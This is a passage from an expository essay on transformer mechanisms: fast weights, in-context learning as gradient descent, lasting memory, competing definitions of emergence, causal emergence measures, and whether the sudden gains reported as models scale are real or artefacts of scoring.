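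Attention without the softmax turns out to be a system of this kind. If the scores act directly as weights, the output for a query q is

v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = Wq,

where k₁ and v₁ are the first token's key and value, and W is a matrix built from all the keys and values so far. Each new token adds a table to W in which every number of its value multiplies every number of its key. In the example, "river" contributes a table with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), and "bank" adds one with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). W then has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1). Applying it to the query of "bank", (1, 1), gives (6, 2), and the water meaning is again three times as strong as the money meaning. The same calculation is therefore a weighted sum over past tokens and also a small linear network whose weights the text has just written.

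The exact equivalence holds only without the softmax. Irie and Gershman explain that the softmax lets a transformer pick out one item sharply from a large store. The simplest fast-weight models have a store of fixed size and perform much worse than ordinary transformers.

Better rules for updating the fast weights narrow the difference. Suppose a fast weight stores a delivery price of 5 euros, and the price then falls to 3. Simply adding the new value would give 8. DeltaNet compares the new value with what its fast weights already predict and corrects the error, so a full correction changes the 5 to 3. Irie and Gershman show that each correction is a step of gradient descent on the squared error, so the network does a little regression on its input after its training has finished.

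Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, extend the idea to standard transformers, including the softmax. They redescribe attention as a set of small networks in which the outputs of some become the weights of others. The prompt's keys and values are then "dynamic parameters", while those fixed in training are static. The redescribed network computes exactly the same function as the original, so this doesn't imply any new ability, but it does make it harder to say that a transformer only applies what training has fixed.

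By their reconstruction, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion static parameters, generates 4,718,592 dynamic parameters for every token in the prompt. At its limit of 2,048 tokens, that makes about 9.7 billion, or 5.5% of the number of static parameters. The two numbers would be equal for a prompt of about 37,000 tokens, which is too long for GPT-3 but not for many later models.

The count is generous, because exactly half of it comes from places where the network adds one list of numbers to another. Most engineers would call the added numbers ordinary intermediate results, but Giunti and Garavaglia treat them as weights. They also warn that the ratio doesn't measure how much the dynamic parameters contribute to the output.

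Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) argue in *The Transformer Paradigm* that dynamic parameters amount to a new principle of inference, though they acknowledge that earlier fast-weight networks also had them. They illustrate this with a Turing test in which judges talked to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and had to say which was human. Judges took the model for the human in 72.8% of 254 tests when it had a 187-word prompt describing a personality and a style, but in only 35.5% of 141 tests when it had a 21-word prompt that just told it to convince the judge.

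This result shows how strongly a prompt can change a model's behaviour, but any system that responds to instructions could show a similar difference, whatever its internal workings. Giunti and Garavaglia don't offer it as a test of their account. At some synapses in the brain, one nerve fibre contacts the end of another and changes how much transmitter the second releases, so that one cell's activity sets the strength of another's connection. Giunti and Garavaglia suggest that brains could build something like dynamic parameters from such synapses, but they leave open whether language processing depends on them.

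### Learning a regression from the prompt

If a prompt can write weights, the model may be able to learn from it. In-context learning is a change in behaviour caused by examples or instructions in the prompt, with the trained weights unchanged. Shivam Garg and colleagues tested it in 2022 in a setting where they knew exactly what the model had to learn.

Researchers made a linear rule by choosing 20 random weights, then wrote a prompt containing random inputs of 20 numbers each and the rule's output for each input. The prompt ended with a new input, and a transformer had to predict its output. Every training prompt used a different rule, so memorising rules did not help. On new rules, the trained transformer predicted almost as well as least squares, which can recover such a rule exactly from 20 examples. Other transformers trained in the same way learned more complicated rules from their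 prompts, including decision trees and small neural networks.

In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how attention could do this. Suppose the prompt contains two examples of a rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks about 3. Gradient descent starts with a weight of 0, so the errors on the two examples are 2 and 4. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to

0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1,

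and the prediction for 3 is therefore 3.

Attention without the softmax can get the same answer directly. Each example's key is its input, its value is 0.1 times its output, and the query is 3. The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, the values are 0.2 and 0.4, and the result is 3 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.4 = 3. The layer can also replace the examples' outputs with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. A second layer then adds 3 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5, as a second step of gradient descent would. Further layers bring it closer to the right answer, 6.

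Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single layer of this type on regression prompts, and it came to behave almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, apparently because they had learned an improved version of it.

It is doubtful whether large language models learn from their prompts in this way. Nobody trains them on prompts full of random regressions, and their attention includes the softmax. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi pointed out in 2023 that a gradient step over all the examples gives the same result whatever their order, while a language model's answers often change with the order. They also compared gradient descent with learning from the prompt in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that the two changed its outputs differently.

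In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models classification examples with randomly chosen labels, and on many tasks accuracy barely fell. Gradient descent on random labels would have taught the models nonsense. The examples probably served mostly to show which task to do and what an answer should look like, and the models had already learned how to do it in training. Later work found that the labels affect larger models more, so the balance between recognising a task and learning one seems to vary between models.

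The small transformers are the more instructive case for the deflationary claim. They are trained by regression, and they perform a different regression on each prompt. Training fits a single set of weights to millions of prompts. The trained network then fits a new rule to each prompt, including rules that no training prompt contained. Calling the network "just regression" leaves out the most useful thing to know about it, which is that it can learn.

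### Influence in both directions

In "river bank", the first word changes the numbers for the second, but not the other way round. Most language models work only in this direction, because a token can draw only on the tokens before it. When such a model reads "The bank was closed because the river had flooded it", its stored numbers for "bank" do not change when it reaches "river". It can still work out which kind of bank is meant, but only while processing the later words.

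In some transformers, every token can draw on every other, so words influence each other. But a deep layer can affect a shallow one only through a token the model has written. In the visual cortex, by contrast, a higher area can change what a lower area is doing while the lower area is still processing the same image.

In a Hopfield network, an older design, all the units keep adjusting to one another until the whole pattern stops changing. Irie and Gershman note that attention is mathematically equivalent to a single step of a network of this type. A transformer therefore takes one such step in each layer, then moves on to the next layer, which has different weights, whether or not the pattern has settled.

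The critics' claim about two-way influence correctly describes the standard design, but its consequences for behaviour are less clear. It implies that a model will have trouble wherever a late clue should change an early interpretation, as happens in the earlier example of Fred at the river bank. But a model that notices the clue can write a correction and continue from there, as people do when they misread a sentence and go back.

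### Activity without input

The brain is always active. The neurologist Marcus Raichle has argued that a demanding task usually raises its energy consumption by less than 5%, because so much activity is already going on. A language model, by contrast, does nothing between requests. Once started, it can keep going by using its own output as input, but it stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a limit.

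This difference is real, but it matters less than it sounds. If someone could freeze a brain for an hour and then restart it from the same state, the person's train of thought would be unaffected. The only problem would be that the world had changed in the meantime. A language model's pauses are harmless in the same way when the task stays the same during them, as it does when writing a proof or a letter. Software can also prompt the model at regular intervals to check whether anything needs doing. This lets the model act without a user's request, although a timer starts each run.

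### Coupling to a world in real time

Speed matters when the task keeps changing while a system responds. The mechanical governor responds continuously to the engine, as Braitenberg's carts do to a lamp. A chatbot receives a complete message, then writes a complete reply without receiving any new information.

Gregoromichelaki and Mills explain why models can still learn so much from text. Written language is more stable than speech, so it preserves large-scale patterns in how people use words, and a learner can pick these up without taking part in the conversations that produced them. In live conversation, people keep revising how they use words and can develop private routines within a few minutes. Gregoromichelaki and Mills want theories of language to start from such interaction. They don't rule out machines taking part in it, and they argue for recognising non-biological forms of agency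 too.

Next-token prediction does not require a conversation to proceed in complete turns. Moshi, a speech model released in 2024 by the French laboratory Kyutai, processes its own voice and the other speaker's as parallel streams in steps of 80 milliseconds. It can therefore listen while it talks and respond to an interruption. Like an electronic governor, it can work in discrete steps as long as they are short compared with the events it has to respond to.

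Slow responses become a problem when a model controls a robot. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 controlled a robot arm by producing movements as tokens, and its largest version produced one to three actions a second. A ball rolling at half a metre per second travels 17 to 50 centimetres between actions at that rate. Designers can divide the work between models. The company Figure says its Helix system, announced in 2025, uses a large model that updates its view of the scene 7 to 9 times a second and a much smaller transformer that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Slow response is therefore a limitation of particular systems, and it depends on their size and hardware at least as much as on token prediction.

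Many software agents have a slower but otherwise similar loop. A coding agent changes a program, runs it, reads the error message and changes the program again. Each action changes what the agent responds to next, as it does for Simon's ant on the beach. The files stay as they are while the model is thinking, so the agent can take as long as it needs.

### Lasting change

In the usual arrangement, using a model doesn't change its trained weights, so whatever it learns from its prompt, including dynamic parameters and rules inferred from examples, disappears when the text is cleared. The critics' claim about lasting change is therefore correct for a standard model in use, and it is probably the most serious of the five.

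One remedy is to keep a record outside the network. Voyager, a 2023 system built on GPT-4, played Minecraft by writing small programs, running them, and using the game's feedback to fix them. It saved the programs that worked in a library and could reuse them to solve new tasks in a new Minecraft world. GPT-4's weights never changed, but the system as a whole kept what it learned from experience. Summaries of past conversations let chatbots do the same. Such records are limited because they hold only what a model can put into words or code, and the model has to find and reread the right entry each time.

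The other remedy is continual learning, in which the weights themselves keep changing. The main obstacle is that new learning tends to overwrite old. For example, if a model predicts a price as weight × distance, and training in one city has set the weight to 1, further training in a city where the right weight is 2 will make the model wrong about the first city. A large network has more capacity to represent both cities, but the same weights serve many purposes, and gradient descent reduces error only on the current examples. Mixing old examples into the new training data reduces the overwriting. Some neuroscientists think the brain does something similar when the hippocampus, a structure involved in forming memories, replays recent events during sleep.

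In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a language model write its own training material. The model read a passage, wrote notes on what followed from it, and then trained briefly on them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward notes that improved its answers. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But when the researchers gave it one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined.

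The transformer's design allows its weights to change after release, and developers do retrain their models. They usually retrain in large batches, partly because forgetting is hard to control and partly because a model that changed with every conversation would be hard to test. An ordinary brain, by contrast, stores something from almost every experience without anyone arranging it.

A person can be intelligent without forming new memories of events. Surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could remember almost nothing new for more than a few minutes. He still held conversations and scored above average on an intelligence test. Unlike a model with frozen weights, he could also learn some skills. He got better at tracing shapes in a mirror over several days, though each day he had no memory of having practised. But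 he couldn't live independently. A model without lasting memory could likewise do well on any task that fits into one session and still be a poor replacement for an employee who has spent a year learning how an office works.

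## What emergence means and what would count as evidence for it

A system of interacting parts can have abilities that none of the parts has. Defenders of neural networks often call such abilities emergent, but the word has at least four meanings, and a critic can agree that an ability is emergent in some of these senses without conceding anything.

### One traffic jam, four definitions

Suppose vans drive round a one-lane ring road with 10 places. At each step, a van moves forward one place if the place ahead is empty, and otherwise waits. Here are three steps with six vans, where 1 is a van and 0 is an empty place. The vans move to the right, and a van that leaves on the right re-enters on the left.

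| Step | Road |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 |

The queue of three vans starts in places 7 to 9 and moves back one place per step, although no van goes backwards. With five vans or fewer, every queue eventually dissolves. With six or more, there is always a queue. A van's long-run average speed is then the number of empty places divided by the number of vans, which here is 4/6, or 0.67 places per step.

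In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Large collections of particles need concepts and laws of their own. The queue is emergent in this sense, because the rule for a van doesn't refer to queues, and the formula for the average speed doesn't include each van's position.

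The philosopher Mark Bedau defined a property as weakly emergent if one can derive it only by simulating the parts. The patterns of Rule 110 are an example. The vans' average speed isn't weakly emergent, since the formula gives it directly.

The philosopher David Chalmers calls a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. The queue is clearly not strongly emergent. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case, but many philosophers deny that consciousness is strongly emergent.

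In machine learning, the usual definition comes from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, notes that they cited Anderson's essay. The permanent queue fits their definition because it is absent with five vans and present with six. But you can show this by counting queues, without learning anything about how the vans move.

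### Which kind the composition argument needs

Of these four senses, only strong emergence conflicts with reductive explanation, which explains what a whole does in terms of its parts and their interactions. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts, even if we can only discover it by running the system.

According to the composition argument, a brain can be intelligent although none of its cells is. This requires only weak emergence, and the argument would hold even if somebody found a shortcut for deriving behaviour from neurons. It is therefore no objection that a network's answers follow entirely from its weights and inputs. Strong emergence would make machine intelligence harder to defend, because if intelligence depended on extra laws that apply to living tissue, copying the brain's arrangement in a computer might not be enough.

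In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that networks have "genuine emergent properties" that nobody can derive analytically from the activity of single neurons. His most striking evidence is a 2021 experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about 10^-10 could affect training as much as replacing all the starting weights. This makes it practically impossible to predict a network's final weights without training it. But the weather is also extremely sensitive to small changes, and meteorologists don't conclude from this that storms involve anything beyond physics. Havlík himself says that a trained network with fixed weights is, in theory, deterministic. His evidence supports weak emergence but not strong emergence.

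Networks that start from different random weights also often end up about equally accurate. Someone who wants to know whether a network will recognise cats may not need its exact weights.

### Coarse-graining that still predicts

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, base their definition on this kind of economy. They hold that a claim of emergence requires at least a coarse-graining, which replaces many low-level variables with a few high-level ones that still predict what the system does. Describing water molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of every molecule, while fluid dynamics requires only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once an engineer knows them, further facts about individual molecules hardly improve the prediction. Similarly, the number of vans on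 the ring road screens off their positions for predicting the average speed.

This definition doesn't require a sudden change. Krakauer and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers call sudden improvements "emergent", or abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have, but don't identify any high-level variables.

They also distinguish systems by where their complexity comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, which physicists and chemists study, many nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complex structure. Silicon and oxygen atoms form quartz, which generates a voltage under pressure, although nobody selected the atoms for that purpose. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, absorb structure from complicated surroundings by adjusting their parts individually. Much of what a language model does may be complicated because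 human writing is complicated, just as Simon's ant takes a complicated path because the beach is uneven.

Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties. Each bird in a flock keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock steers around obstacles. To claim emergence here, a researcher has to describe both the rule each bird follows and what the flock does. For a language model, that means finding the high-level variables and showing how the weights and activations produce them.

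Krakauer and colleagues add that one would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it into a network. This confuses a system's history with its present organisation. They accept that every engineered system, including a pocket calculator, screens off microscopic details. If a network adds numbers by carrying digits, that description predicts its answers, whether or not anyone trained it to carry. The deflationary claim is about what a network can do now, so the network's history matters less than whether such a description works.

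### The five conditions

According to Krakauer and colleagues, the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description. Enough molecules make a fluid.
2. Criticality: the system reorganises rapidly as some control variable changes, as water does when it freezes.
3. Compression: the system forms a shorter internal representation of its data and uses it to perform better.
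4. Novel bases: the system discovers a small set of components that it can combine to describe all its data, much as a screen mixes every colour from red, green and blue.
5. Generalization: what the system acquired for one task helps it with different ones. Some groups of neurons that map physical space also process information that has nothing to do with space.

They find the evidence from language models suggestive but incomplete on all five. Sudden gains in accuracy as models grow look a little like water freezing, but freezing is driven by temperature, which is a single number, while the scale of a model covers billions of interdependent weights and a huge body of text. Double descent doesn't count, since linear regression shows it too. The best candidate for compression is a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and seems to represent the board internally.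 For generalization, they cite evidence that models trained on language can continue the numerical output of physical systems without further training.

Krakauer and colleagues find an example from unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive than double descent itself. As an image network's error passed its peak, the statistical pattern of its weights changed from one mathematical form to another, which suggests that the network had started to use different features. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability.

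The phrase "at least some" leaves the standard rather vague. An observer can test generalization from outside the system, so a system that met only that condition would count as emergent on behaviour alone. Krakauer and colleagues rule this out by requiring a predictive coarse-graining, which leaves the five conditions as kinds of supporting evidence.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Krakauer and colleagues argue that a sudden gain in performance needn't involve emergence, because training may complete a program bit by bit, as a programmer does. If a program lacks only its last loop, it can fail every test until the programmer adds the loop, then pass them all. The researchers also describe a limiting case in which language contains so much information about the world that a model could match it detail by detail, without forming any simpler picture.

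Block's lookup machine replies perfectly from a stored table and compresses nothing. A real model has no room for such a table, so if it answers most new questions well, it must be using some regularity in them. It could be using one general method or thousands of rules of thumb, and finding out which usually requires examining its internal workings.

Observing behaviour can also help researchers decide which mechanisms to look for. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025) recommends sorting language models' behaviour into categories that explain their performance across many tasks, and using those categories to guide the search.

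A network could behave adaptively even if no one has found a simple description of how it does so. If a courier reaches every address despite closed bridges, floods and wrong street signs, she has shown adaptive behaviour, whether or not neuroscientists ever find the variables in her brain that explain it. So incomplete evidence of emergence doesn't show that a model lacks complex adaptive behaviour.

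### More with less

Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard for intelligence. They define an emergent capability as the ability to do a task using new internal coarse-grainings. Emergent intelligence is the use of such coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems, often by adapting an idea from one area to another with only small changes. Their example is the inverse square law, by which doubling the distance from a source cuts the strength of its effect to a quarter. Physicists apply it to gravity, electric charge and sound.

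A calculator has many efficient procedures but can't turn one into another. A mathematician may be worse at arithmetic and still be more intelligent, because she does "more with less", using a few basic ideas to explain more and more. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that language models do "more with more", adding abilities by adding machinery. They cite Anthropic researchers who found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in simple contexts, and mention the models' high energy use.

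Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that this standard would exclude most human intelligence. He cites a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, who asked people how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the surrounding healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people found the solution when nobody told them the story was relevant. With an explicit hint, everyone found it in one experiment, and 76% gave a complete or partial solution in another.

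Experts' skills often don't carry over to similar tasks. Radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Wally in a picture book. Chess experts remember real positions far better than novices do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary new rules. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large collection of specialised responses, and that millions of specialised AI modules could therefore amount to general intelligence.

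Kilov's evidence shows that people transfer ideas less often than they like to think, but it doesn't show that they don't use compression. The chess result is what we would expect if experts compress positions into familiar groups of pieces, because a random position contains few such groups. He also suggests that scientists who find several unifying principles may just be the lucky few among thousands who try, but the inverse square law would be just as economical if someone had found it by luck.

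A more serious weakness of the archipelago is that it may have no expert module for a new kind of problem. Kilov could add more modules, but new situations combine familiar elements in too many ways for each combination to have its own. The modules would need some way of working together, but Kilov describes them as isolated.

Whether efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence depends on what the system is saving. A delivery robot that used a hundred times as much energy as a human courier, but always found a way round a closed bridge, would be wasteful but no less adaptive. Needing few examples does affect adaptiveness, because a new situation usually provides few, and a system that needs thousands will adapt too late. A compact representation is useful for a similar reason, since a rule that covers many cases may also cover the next one, but its compactness matters only if it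 does. Krakauer and colleagues group low energy use, compact ideas and fast learning together, but only fast learning is hard to separate from adaptive behaviour.

### Change through instruction

The hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiments took one sentence, and Krakauer and colleagues regard such rapid change through language as a mark of human intelligence. In research they describe, monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols, and the context determined which set applied. By trial and error, both species developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus that let them work out the context. When an experimenter explained the task in words, people could form the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a language model.

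In-context learning meets the behavioural half of this demand. A sentence in the prompt can switch a model from translating a text to summarising it, and Garg's small transformers inferred a new rule from examples without any change to their weights. The internal half is harder to meet because every prompt, even a meaningless one, changes a transformer's activations. A researcher would have to show that an explanation produces a compact internal structure and that this structure controls the answers. Ideally, they would also show that it resembles what the model would have learned from long practice.

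A 2023 experiment by Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson provides partial evidence. They gave language models a few examples of a simple task, such as translating single words, and copied one list of numbers from a middle layer. When they inserted this list as the model processed a new word without examples in the prompt, the model did the task with most of its usual accuracy. The original prompt had therefore produced a compact internal state that controlled what the model did. But that prompt contained examples rather than an explanation. The models had also probably learned to translate such words during training, whereas the symbol pairings were new to the people and the monkeys.

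### Effective information

Whether a high-level description beats a low-level one need not be a matter of taste. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, compare the two with a measure called effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records the next state. Effective information is the amount, in bits, that the chosen state tells her about the next one:

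effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty left once the current state is known.

If n outcomes are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two outcomes and 2 bits for four.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example with four states. Suppose each state is a depot where a van can spend the night. Three depots are in the north of a city, and a van at any of them spends the next night at one of the three at random, possibly the same one. The fourth is in the south, and a van there stays there.

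If the experimenter starts the van at each depot equally often, it is equally likely to be at any of the four the next night, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing that the van started in the north leaves three possibilities, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and knowing that it started in the south leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is three quarters of 1.58, or 1.19 bits.

We can now group the northern depots into a single state, "north". The experimenter starts the van in the north half the time and in the south half the time, and it always stays in the region where it started.

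| Description | Uncertainty about the next state | Left once the current state is known | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four depots | 2 bits | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| North and south | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The coarser description scores higher, and Hoel calls this causal emergence. He compares the grouping to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct messages over a noisy line but sends them reliably.

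The main criticism is that using equal odds in both descriptions changes how often the van starts at each depot, and that this change produces the entire gain in this example. With four states, the experimenter starts the van at the southern depot a quarter of the time, but with two states she starts it there half the time. If she keeps the odds at a quarter, the grouped description also scores 0.81 bits. If she instead starts the van in the south half the time and at each northern depot a sixth of the time, the detailed description also scores 1 bit.

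Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object in *Causal Emergence* that such odds are added artificially and may have nothing to do with how the system normally behaves. They also show that the highest-scoring description can group states with quite different effects. In another of Hoel's examples, it treats two states as the same even though the first never leads to either of two other states and the second leads to one of them three times out of seven. Eberhardt and Lee compare this to measuring total cholesterol when two types of cholesterol affect the heart differently. The result can also depend on whether one groups the states before or after combining two time steps. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes some later versions of the theory that therefore also require the high-level states to predict the low-level ones to a set accuracy.

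Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, acknowledges the problem with the odds and offers a revised theory. It scores a description from 0 to 1 by how reliably causes lead to their effects and how clearly effects identify their causes. With equal odds, the four depots score 0.41 and the two regions score 1. He reports that high-level descriptions can still score higher when both levels use the odds observed in the system itself. *Consilience in Causation* likewise finds causal emergence with more than a dozen measures of causation, and reports that effective information was the most conservative. However, the revised score gives no credit for detail. A light switch with two positions and a dimmer with 256 reliable settings both score 1, although their effective information is 1 bit and 8 bits respectively.

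None of this amounts to strong emergence. Hoel's 2026 paper says causal emergence can occur even when the high level reduces fully to the low one, as in the depots, although the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, read the earlier papers as claiming that scientific reductionism is false. Causal emergence isn't a sign of intelligence either, since a van that wanders between depots has it.

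Causal emergence doesn't require randomness, and a trained network with fixed weights needn't contain any. It can also occur when many different states lead to the same result. Hoel describes a six-gate circuit with no randomness whose effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits after grouping. A network that gives the same answer to thousands of different cat pictures also merges many states into one.

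*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tests for causal emergence in networks with a different measure, Ψ. Roughly, Ψ is high when a representation as a whole predicts more than its parts do one at a time. During training, Ψ in a narrow middle layer fell at first and later rose as the networks began to generalise, in some cases well after they had fitted their training data. Networks with higher Ψ tended to do better on new examples, and harder tasks produced higher values. This is better evidence than a jump in test scores because it connects a change inside the network to its performance on new cases. But the connection is a correlation, and a high Ψ doesn't identify the high-level variables or show that the network uses them.

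## Sudden gains with scale as evidence of emergence

Most claims that language models have emergent abilities rest on test scores. Researchers give the same test to small and large models, find that the small ones do no better than guessing while the large ones do well, and infer that a new ability has appeared. How sudden the change looks depends partly on how they score the answers.

### The jumps reported in 2022

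The best-known example is three-digit addition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a large gain in arithmetic between the second-largest model and the largest. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Yet average error at predicting text falls smoothly as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues consider these results compatible because performance on one task can be harder to predict than average performance, just as a single day's weather is harder to predict than the seasonal average.

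*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of similar abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. Its main examples are eight tasks on which models from five families (GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM) scored near chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond that size. The tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Some techniques also worked only in large models. For example, asking for a chain of thought worked better than asking for a direct answer only in models with at least about 100 billion parameters.

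One of the eight tasks shows the risk of reading too much into a model's failure. The task tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its one-directional design or its training on next-token prediction was the cause. PaLM, which had the same basic design and training task, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

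The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. All these models are now old, but researchers still disagree about what the sudden gains mean.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a ten-token answer earns a mark only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

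| Chance that each token is right | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The same thing happens when the training error, or loss, falls steadily with size. If L is the loss per token, the chance of a correct token is e^(−L), and the chance of ten correct tokens is e^(−10L). If the loss starts at 0.8 and halves each time the model becomes ten times larger, the share of ten-token answers that are fully correct at the first five sizes is 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. A plot of these scores alone would show almost nothing for the first two sizes and then a rapid rise.

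Small tests make the rise look sharper. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell from its scores how gradual the improvement was between those sizes.

We can apply this to three-digit addition by treating each answer as three separate digits. Whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would then correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. That is still a large improvement, but it no longer looks like an ability appearing from nowhere. (GPT-3's tokens can contain more than one digit, so this is only an illustration.)

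Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, they also found that even the small models were right more often than chance.

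They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules: exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, and multiple-choice grading, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability. Multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, since with two options, raising the right one's probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one. The 92% would be less striking if most of the tests used these rules anyway, though many also used others.

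In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced sudden jumps in the measured ability of image networks, which hadn't shown such jumps before. A standard network for reading handwritten digits improved smoothly as it grew. When they gave it credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly, with groups of up to ten images, an "emergent" ability appeared. They produced the same effect in networks that compress and reconstruct photographs by counting only reconstructions whose error was below a chosen cutoff.

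These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they don't show that scoring rules created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had noticed in 2022 that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They objected that this improvement didn't explain why the scores later rose sharply or let anyone predict when they would.

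### Whole answers and partial credit

For many purposes, such as calculating an invoice, the whole answer has to be right. Havlík argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for mastery of a task, not only about the score's mathematical form. Complex adaptive behaviour is defined by achieving a result, so tests for it should count completed tasks.

A jump in completed tasks is therefore a real change in what a model can do, even if each step improved gradually. But it isn't evidence of an equally abrupt change inside the model. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that looks sudden on one score and gradual on another should count as emergent. Wei's definition doesn't specify which score to use, so people who accept the same measurements can still answer differently.

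### Thresholds in the training loss

Some abrupt changes remain even when smoother scores are used. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models of different sizes on different amounts of the same English and Chinese text, then compared each model's loss with its scores on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size, so a small model that had trained for longer could match a larger one.

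On eight of the question sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were an English exam, a Chinese exam and two sets of mathematical word problems, scores stayed no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% on average (geometric mean).

Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability of the correct option, which changes continuously, and still found the threshold. They also used the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right ones, so lower is better. Du's Brier scores did improve before the threshold, but that needn't mean the models had learned any answers. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in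 a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 without knowing anything more. The score can therefore improve smoothly as a model becomes less overconfident, even if its knowledge stays the same.

Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the threshold is a bend in the curve rather than a jump. This value applies only to this text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Du and colleagues warn that losses from models trained on different text aren't directly comparable, and that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

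### The same model trained many times

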